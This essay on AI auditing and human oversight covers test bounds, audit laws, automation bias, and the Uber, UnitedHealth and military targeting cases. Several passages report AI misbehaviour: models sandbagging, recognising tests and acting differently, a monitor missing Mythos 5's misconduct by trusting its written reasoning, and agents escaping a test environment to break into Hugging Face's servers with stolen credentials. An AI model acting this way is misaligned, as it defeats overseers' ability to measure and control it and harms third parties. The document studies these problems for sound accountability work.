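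Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they made the agent perform slightly worse. The agent often followed false leads, or saw the relevant evidence but failed to work out what it meant.

This complicates the case for white-box access but doesn't overturn it. The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools. It also had no access to the training data, which Marks's successful teams had. The tools that worked best are unavailable through an ordinary chat window, so an auditor would still have to ask the developer for them. The success rates may also overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit, where nobody would say which of ten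 guesses was right.

Query access looks weaker against models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform in tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Sheshadri et al., 2025) reports that query access was not enough to identify such models. The game involved ten models and one auditing team, and the paper warns that it cannot provide a detection rate.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an auditor runs the triage tool on 3,000 patients' records and it makes no serious errors. Its failure rate may still be above zero, but a short calculation gives a plausible upper limit.

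If the tool fails with probability p each time, and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the auditor looks for the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. That record is compatible with 1,000 serious errors among a million patients in departments that use the tool.

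| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the true rate may be far lower. A single failure among the 3,000 tests would raise it to about 1.6 in 1,000. A bound of 1 in 1,000 might be excellent for a tool that replaces a process with a high error rate, but it would offer little reassurance about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Testing that model three million times by hand to lower the bound is impossible.

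The average can also hide how well the system performs on the patients who matter most. If only 30 of the 3,000 records came from women who had heart attacks without chest pain, a perfect score on those 30 would give an upper bound of about 10% on the error rate for women like the patient in the triage case. An auditor who reports only the total would tell the hospital almost nothing about them.

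The formula depends on two assumptions that are easy to break. The tests must be independent, so a hundred rewordings of the same question do not count as a hundred tests. They must also resemble the cases the tool will be used on. Testing it on three thousand records that clerks had typed out in full would give no bound on how often it misreads a nurse's shorthand. An auditor who spends a week looking for failures may learn more than one who samples records at random, but a search that finds none doesn't give a failure rate.

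### Models that recognise tests

The second assumption fails more seriously if the model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in each. The 3/n formula then gives an upper bound only on the failure rate in tests. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of an auditor's tests as tests and always behaves well in those. If the auditor runs 3,000 tests and finds no bad behaviour, only 300 of them are evidence of how the model ordinarily behaves, and the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the model recognises every test, the auditor can't get a bound by running more of them. The 1 in 100 figure also assumes that the unrecognised tests are typical of real use, and an auditor will rarely know what share the model recognised.

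A model that recognizes a test may look worse than it is. In simulated exercises, Anthropic's newer models did severe harm only when their reasoning described the setting as fake, so an auditor can't assume that the true rate of harm is always higher than the measured one.

A simple triage tool is unlikely to recognise a test, but its supplier might. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends running tests where the company cannot watch them and having the company promise not to train on the questions. Auditors can also plant distinctive data among the questions to help detect whether the company has broken that promise.

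These precautions do little against a model that detects from a task's content that the task is artificial. To test such a model, auditors need test cases that closely resemble real ones, or records of what the model did for actual customers. They can also look in the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognized a test. This is a better argument for white-box access than the results of AuditBench, though the methods for reading that activity are still unreliable.

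### Stated reasons as evidence

Many AI systems can give reasons for what they do, and *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors could treat these reasons as a kind of testimony. It calls the system a "proxy actor", whose account a forum can examine, without claiming that the system is morally responsible.

They tested the idea on three small models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Pixtral families. They trained one copy of each on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, from a dataset that draws on Reddit discussions, and another copy on inverted versions of those rules. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas. In one type, an assistant in a personnel department discovers that a qualified candidate lost a job because of favouritism, and must choose whether to process the decision silently or tell the candidate. The researchers also varied the system prompt,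 the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of the models' stated reasons by type without knowing which version of the model had produced each one.

In the sample, 40% of the original LLaMA model's answers cited safety rules and another 40% cited moral principles. For the copy trained on inverted rules, 85% cited self-interest, often in phrases such as "protect reputation". Pixtral's answers shifted in the same direction, but many were incoherent, and Qwen's mostly continued to give moral reasons. Words that were common in a model's training data were also common in its reasons, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.90. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that auditors could use this link to trace a harmful action back to the training data that made it more likely.

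Responsibility is harder to trace than those figures suggest. An unfavourable system prompt made the original LLaMA model also cite self-interest in 85% of its answers, with no change to its training. A prompt favouring honesty made even the badly trained copy cite moral principles every time. So an auditor who reads a selfish reason cannot tell whether to question the developer who trained the model or the deployer who wrote its instructions, and a principled reason does not rule out bad training. The percentages also come from only about 20 answers for each combination of model and prompt. The paper is also inconsistent about harm, because keeping a confidence counts as the safe choice in its design but concealment counts as misconduct in its results.

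The main objection is that a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues accept this, but reply that accountability has always rested on the account an actor offers, because a forum can't observe anyone's inner processes. They add that even a reason invented afterwards reveals the model's priorities.

Officials and doctors also give reasons nobody can verify directly, as the reply says. But a forum compares what they say with documents and other witnesses, and it can punish them for lying, which gives them a motive to be truthful that a model lacks. Stated reasons can also mislead. The models trained on inverted rules produced accounts at least as explicit and consistent as the others, and Anthropic's automated monitor missed most of Mythos 5's misconduct when it accepted the model's written reasoning.

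An auditor can still use a stated reason as a lead. If the triage tool's explanation for a low rating mentions the absence of chest pain, the auditor can add chest pain to the record and run the case again. To do this, the auditor needs a log of the prompt and the model version.

### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers. The cost figures are the paper's own rough estimates.

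| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
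| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models and training data, and any process or relevant employee | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware, visits at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A level describes how confident the auditor is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general, and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 it judged level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, and would gain from a larger market for audits, but the paper acknowledges how little the cheapest audits can detect.

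It also explains how an accurate audit can mislead. A company may run dozens of models while the auditor examines only those with the fewest problems, or the system's owner may relax a filter the week after the test. The paper recommends that each conclusion specify the version and settings it covers, and expire when either changes. A hospital could apply the same rule to its triage tool.

### Who appoints, pays and publishes

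An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient. One response is to require third-party audits, as Illinois does in the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the only AI law in the United States with such a requirement, though members of Congress have drafted a bill under which the federal government would license auditors.

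From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must receive all the materials reasonably necessary for its work, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

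These rules prevent a company from buying a favourable report outright, but an auditor still has a reason to please the company in the hope of being hired again next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes this as a serious weakness, because letting companies choose their auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries. It proposes stricter independence at its two highest levels of assurance, and from level 3 someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

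The Illinois audit is also narrower than an assessment of whether a model is safe. The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. Those rules largely require the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, so a developer could pass by carefully following a weak one. The audit clause does not expressly entitle the auditor to query the model or inspect its parameters, although an auditor could argue that this access was reasonably necessary.

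Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to state officials. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. The lead auditor must sign the report. Readers will learn the audit's method and what kinds of information the auditor reviewed, so they can judge how far to trust a clean result.

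New York City's experience suggests that such duties achieve little unless someone enforces them. Its Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results publicly and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. In December 2025 the state comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city's agency had found one.

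According to the comptroller's notice, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The law depended on employers to reveal the AI use that would trigger scrutiny. A rejected applicant who doesn't know software screened her has no reason to look for an audit or to complain that it is missing. A public register of the tools in use would help more here than a better method of measuring bias.

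### Staff who talk to auditors

Auditors learn much of what they know about a company's decisions from its employees, who may risk their jobs by speaking. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. One of them connects his dismissal to his dealings with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

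*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives the two sides' incompatible accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details.

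Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly.

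OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may legitimately punish an employee who leaks secrets, even to an auditor. But the dispute could harm later audits whoever is right, because employees unsure what they may tell an auditor will probably say less. METR did publish a detailed report on the incident in late August, before the dismissals became public.

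*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends settling such matters beforehand, through agreements that define what auditors may examine, independent mediation for disputes, and protected channels for employees to report problems. An agreement could also list what staff may share and with whom. OpenAI could then have pointed to the rule it says the researchers broke, or the researchers could have shown that they followed it.

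## What operators need in order to catch errors

An audit can reveal how often a triage tool is wrong, but the nurse has to judge whether it is wrong about the patient in front of her. She has a few minutes, a rating on a screen and whatever training the hospital gave her. If she accepts a bad rating, investigators will probably ask why she missed the error, but blaming her is fair only if she had a realistic chance of catching it.

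### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act puts its oversight duties on organisations. Under Article 14, in the European Commission's current text, the supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supplier must enable those people to:

- understand the system's relevant abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
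- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override the output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely

Article 26, also in the European Commission's text, requires the hospital to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the tool and suspend its use if there is reason to think that following the instructions could be dangerous. Neither article imposes a duty on the nurse, whose obligations come from her contract and her profession. If she missed an error because nobody had told her about a known weakness, that counts against the hospital or the supplier. Like the documentation rules, the two articles do not yet apply to triage tools.

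Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies, but the EU weakened it in July 2026. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The amended version, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires them to "support the development" of literacy without obliging them to guarantee any specific level. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission wanted to drop the duty, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in this form. A hospital could probably comply by running a sensible course, even if the nurse still didn't know afterwards that the tool performs badly on patients without chest pain.

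It is also hard to set a clear standard for effective oversight, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses. An inspector can easily confirm that the screen has an override button and that the nurses attended their training. To find out whether the nurses catch errors, someone has to count the errors they catch and the correct ratings they overturn.

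### When overriding helps

Suppose the tool is right with probability *a*. The nurse corrects a share *c* of its errors, but she also wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct ratings. The two of them together are right with probability

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

This is higher than *a*, the tool's accuracy alone, only if

(1 − a)c > af

The left side is what the nurse gains by correcting errors, and the right side is what she loses by overturning correct ratings. If the tool is right 90% of the time, there are nine correct ratings for every wrong one, so *c* must be more than nine times *f*.

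Take a nurse who catches half of the tool's errors and overturns only 5% of its correct ratings, which sounds like good work.

| Tool's accuracy alone | How many times larger than *f* must *c* be? | Accuracy with this nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 83.8% |
| 90% | 9 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 92.8% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.6% |

The same reviewer can greatly improve the results of a mediocre tool, barely improve those of a good one, and worsen those of an excellent one. A hospital that buys a better tool and changes nothing else may find that its human check now causes more errors than it prevents.

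The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but in triage, leaving someone with a heart attack in the waiting room is much worse than giving a bed to someone with indigestion. Suppose the nurse only ever moves patients up the queue, and missing one emergency is as bad as moving nine patients up unnecessarily. If the tool's low ratings are right 90% of the time, she does more good than harm as long as she overrides a larger share of the wrong low ratings than of the right ones. But moving a patient up unnecessarily does more harm as the department fills up, because somebody else waits longer.

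### Knowing limits and knowing reasons

Telling the nurse to be more sceptical will probably raise both *c* and *f*, which may not help. She needs a way to tell the tool's wrong ratings from its correct ones.

Knowing the tool's limits can do this. Suppose the tool makes 100 errors among 1,000 patients, and 50 of them are among the 100 patients who have possible heart symptoms but no chest pain. The tool is right only half the time for that group, so the ratio that *c* must exceed is 1 instead of 9. For the other 900 patients, it rises to 17. A nurse who knows this can rely on her own judgement for the small group and mostly leave the other ratings alone. She does not need to know why the tool gave any patient a particular rating.

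An explanation of a particular output is most useful to someone who knows enough to criticise it. If the screen shows that the absence of chest pain lowered the woman's rating, a nurse who knows that heart attacks can occur without chest pain will see that this is a poor reason, but a nurse who does not know this may find it convincing.

Some experimental evidence supports putting the system's limits first. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people decided, with a program's advice, whether hotel reviews were genuine. Telling participants how accurate the program was helped them more than showing them a heatmap of the words behind its prediction, probably because a heatmap does not show how often the program is right. A single accuracy figure let people weigh the program's judgement against their own, though it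 did not identify which reviews the program had got wrong.

### Accuracy and attention

The formula treats *c* and *f* as fixed, but people may be less attentive when they believe their tool is good. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) tested this on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates were good enough at maths to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's real score. He gave each recruiter one of three AI tools or none, told them how accurate their tool was, and let them practise on the first 12 applications.

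| Recruiter's tool | Tool's accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – |
| Lower quality | 75% | 75.4% | 53% |
| Higher quality | 85% | 74.4% | 74% |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 85% |

Recruiters with no tool spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer, while those with the 85% tool spent no extra time. Dell'Acqua concludes that people with a better tool "fall asleep at the wheel", and that a company may get better decisions by giving its staff a worse tool.

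His explanation is a mathematical model in which checking takes effort, so a recruiter checks only when the tool seems likely enough to be wrong. A more accurate tool leaves fewer cases that seem worth checking, and its remaining errors get through. People make perfect decisions with a useless tool, because they check everything, and with a perfect tool, because they need to check nothing, but they do worse with anything in between. This result depends on the assumption that anyone who makes the effort gets the right answer. That assumption does not fit the recruiters well, because those without a tool were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

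The evidence that the worse tool led to better decisions is also thin. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be chance. It approached statistical significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06) only on a second scale that accounted for the recruiters' confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the written descriptions of the tools also differed. Recruiters read that one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the other had performed "well" and made "some". Either the tools' accuracy or the wording could therefore have changed their behaviour. Collins doubts that the difference in the recruiters' accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

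He instead concludes from the same figures that the recruiters should have left the better tool alone. Their decisions were right 74% of the time, although the tool was right 85% of the time. By the override formula, they must have overturned at least 12% of its correct recommendations, and up to 30% if they also caught every error. Even the recruiters told that their tool was right more than 99% of the time rejected about 15% of its advice, nearly always wrongly.

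Automation bias was only part of the problem, since the same people followed some advice too readily and rejected other advice without good reason. Collins's proposal to remove the human is sensible for a narrow prediction with a measurable answer. It is less suitable for triage, where the nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating and the tool may not have that information.

### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

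Developers often offer explanations to help operators catch errors. An ideal explanation would make people more likely to accept correct advice and to reject wrong advice. In experiments, explanations have increased acceptance of correct advice more reliably than rejection of wrong advice.

Schemmer and colleagues, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), showed 199 people 16 hotel reviews each and asked whether each review was real or fake. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their answer. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the system, highlighted using LIME. The system was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong.

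The informative cases are those where the person and the system disagreed.

| | Kept their own answer when the advice was wrong | Kept their own answer when the advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 71.9% | 70.4% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 69.5% | 61.1% |

Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same people kept their answer almost as often when the advice was right, so they seem mostly to have been stubborn. The highlighted words made them more willing to accept correct advice, though the difference was borderline statistically significant, and had no clear effect on how they handled wrong advice. This helps by lowering *f* without changing *c* much, but it would not have helped the woman with the heart attack, whose nurse needed to reject a rating.

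People find this task very hard, and participants were right only about 55% of the time on their own. An explanation may do more for someone who knows the subject. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and were asked whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased models, the heatmap highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

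Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Advice from the ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. Biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 when heatmaps showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the X-ray. The difference between those two drops could be chance. The clinicians had the medical knowledge to see that the explanation was bad, but most of the drop in accuracy remained. They may not have known how to read a heatmap, which is a different skill from reading an X-ray.

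### Transparent models

People might do better with a model simple enough to see in full than with approximations such as LIME and heatmaps. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that did little more than add up values for features such as floor area and bathrooms. Some participants saw the value the model gave to each feature, while others saw only its prediction, which was the same for both groups.

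The first experiment in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* had 1,250 participants. Near the end, they were shown a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see that figure had the information they needed to spot the mistake, yet they corrected the model less than those who could not see it.

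A second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result. The disadvantage of transparency disappeared in the third, where participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and in the fourth, where a message warned people that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect the extra detail had distracted people from the unusual apartment.

Two inexpensive measures could therefore help the nurse catch the triage tool's errors. The hospital could have her record her own view of the patient's urgency before the rating appears, and the supplier could make the tool flag patients who are unlike those in its training data. The flag would alert her to this limit of the tool while she is assessing the patient, though it would not explain the rating. Both measures take some of the nurse's time, and if the flag appears on every third patient, she will soon learn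 to ignore it.

### Trials since 2025

Language models can explain themselves in fluent sentences, which people find easier to follow than heatmaps, but such explanations do not necessarily help people catch errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without plain-language explanations. Explanations improved appropriate reliance, meaning following correct advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points when the advice came as a single recommendation and by 3.8 points when the system split it into parts. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the improvement did not come from catching more errors. The paper warns against treating the improvement as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

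*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises two other trials with language models. In a large preregistered experiment, explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In the other trial, 400 people solved logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from pictures. The researchers tried showing a permanent disclaimer, highlighting words where the model's uncertainty was high, and giving advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but none generally improved appropriate reliance, presumably because people also rejected more good advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the model inappropriately.

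Readers can use sources and contradictions to check an answer, which they can't do with most explanations. Consistent with this, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to say they relied less on the AI system, while people who used its explanations said they relied on it more. These are only correlations, and sceptical people may be more likely to look at the evidence in the first place.

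*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the advice. This fits most of the results. People can verify a maze solution by following a line drawn along the route, but they can't verify that a review is fake from a list of influential words. The argument also supports Buijsman's idea of a tool that suggests tests, since the nurse can check the test results herself.

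Nearly all of these studies took place online or on paper, where a mistake hurt nobody and the participants had often just started using the system. A nurse who has used the same tool for a year may have learned how it tends to behave. But she may also have stopped checking its ratings, because she has seen it be right thousands of times and seldom hears what happened to the patients she sent to the waiting room. A hospital can help by telling her which ratings turned out to be wrong.

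### The moral crumple zone

If people are this bad at catching errors, it is risky to make them responsible for doing so. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

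One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then had to fly by hand at high altitude, and they stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion concerned their mistakes, but Elish draws attention to the system that had left them with little practice at this kind of flying and then gave them control in an emergency.

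The triage nurse could easily end up in the same position if the hospital's records cover her actions in more detail than her managers' decisions. Officers who approve targets that software recommends could face similar treatment. A company may also find a human reviewer useful because it can blame her, even if she prevents few errors.

But the crumple zone idea can be overused. An operator who ignores an obvious warning has done something wrong, however badly other people designed the system. To tell whether an operator is a crumple zone, a forum has to ask what she could have noticed, how long she had to act, whether she had the authority to, and who else could have prevented the harm.

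### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed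 a one-second delay before any emergency response, to prevent false alarms from making the car brake suddenly. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's own emergency braking while the computer was driving. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Vasquez had been looking down for about a third of the trip, and the NTSB found that she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers disputed this, saying she was only listening to the show and was looking at work messages. She looked up about a second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

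The agency named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and lacking measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It filmed its drivers, but managers rarely watched the recordings.

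In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash.

Vasquez is a poor example of a crumple zone if the term means an operator who could not have done anything. The brake and the steering wheel worked, she knew that her job was to watch, and she did not need to understand the software to see a woman in the road.

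Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's fatal self-driving crash, is a good example of an operator who takes more than her share of the blame. Uber's engineers knew about the one-second delay and the disabled emergency braking, and its managers had removed the second person who might have noticed that Vasquez was looking down. Psychologists have known for decades that people are bad at monitoring displays for rare events, so a lapse by one of Uber's drivers was foreseeable. Uber had several ways to prevent the death and Vasquez had only one, yet the criminal courts dealt only with her. A criminal case decides only whether the people charged are guilty, whereas a civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla* in 2025.

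Better knowledge of the car's limits might have made Vasquez more careful, but it does little to keep a driver attentive through hours in which nothing goes wrong. The NTSB's criticism of Uber's supervision is therefore more useful for preventing another crash. A second driver, or an alarm that sounds when the driver looks away, doesn't depend on anyone's understanding of the software.

### Who decided at UnitedHealth

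Everyone agreed that the computer was driving in Tempe, but the parties to a dispute over health insurance disagree about whether people or software made the decisions. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the company in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*).

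One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after 19 days of therapy, although his doctors thought he needed more, and the family spent about $150,000 on his care over the next year. The plaintiffs say the company let the program, nH Predict, override doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth says it did not use the program to decide coverage. It describes nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says medical directors made the decisions by applying the rules of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans.

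The plaintiffs say that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. A reversal rate that high is good evidence that the company's reviewers missed errors that somebody else could find. But the plaintiffs also treat it as the program's error rate, which does not follow, because they say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients probably had unusually strong cases, and nobody knows how many of the other denials were wrong.

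The staff's freedom to disagree with the program matters more. The news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. On a prediction of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the report is right, an employee who obeyed could correct almost none of the program's errors, however well she understood it. Article 26 of the EU's Act does not apply to her, but she would have had the competence it requires without the authority.

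In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth had told customers in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions, so the contract claim depends on who really made them, which the ruling did not settle.

This question could largely be settled from the company's records, without any account of how nH Predict works. Logs might show how often reviewers departed from the prediction, how long they spent on each file and whether they opened the doctor's notes. Frequent agreement would not be conclusive, since reviewers may agree with a good prediction after careful thought. The evidence against UnitedHealth would be much stronger if reviewers also agreed when the patient's notes plainly contradicted the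 program, or if managers disciplined reviewers who disagreed. Buijsman's imaginary insurer, whose employees judge every possible refusal without AI, could answer far more simply if a patient asked who had refused her claim.

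## What commanders need before they authorise an AI-recommended strike

A commander may have only minutes to check an AI system's recommendation before approving a strike. If she approves a strike on the wrong building, she cannot undo it, whereas an insurer that wrongly stops paying for a patient's care can start paying again.

Armed forces increasingly use AI to recommend strikes. The American military relies on Maven, whose central software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that the Pentagon gave the system long-term status as a "program of record" in March 2026, and that it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

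### The law on attacks

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts that customary law binds it to the same basic principles.

| Rule | What the commander must know about the target | What she must know about the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48 and 52): attack only military objectives | What the building or person is now, and how recent the evidence is | What it actually identifies, such as a type of vehicle or an entry in a database, and how often it errs in similar conditions |
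| Proportionality (Article 51): do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage | Who is likely to be there at that hour, and what the strike would achieve | Whether any casualty estimate it gives depends on old assumptions about how people use the building |
| Precaution (Article 57): do everything feasible to verify the target, limit harm to civilians, and cancel if the target turns out to be civilian | What further checks are possible before the strike | Which checks it performs, and which it leaves to people |

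A mistake about distinction easily leads to a mistake about proportionality. If the file describes a school as a barracks, the casualty estimate will assume soldiers are inside, and the strike will look proportionate. Article 52 is meant to prevent such mistakes by requiring attackers to presume that a school is civilian when they are in doubt about whether it is serving a military purpose. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law of war manual in 2023. But a commander who sees the target labelled "naval compound" may have no doubt, so an old record can remove the protection without anyone deciding to ignore it.

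Courts judge a commander by what she could have known at the time. In 2003, when the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the siege of Sarajevo, it asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This standard, known as the reasonable commander test, excuses honest mistakes but not ignoring information the commander had.

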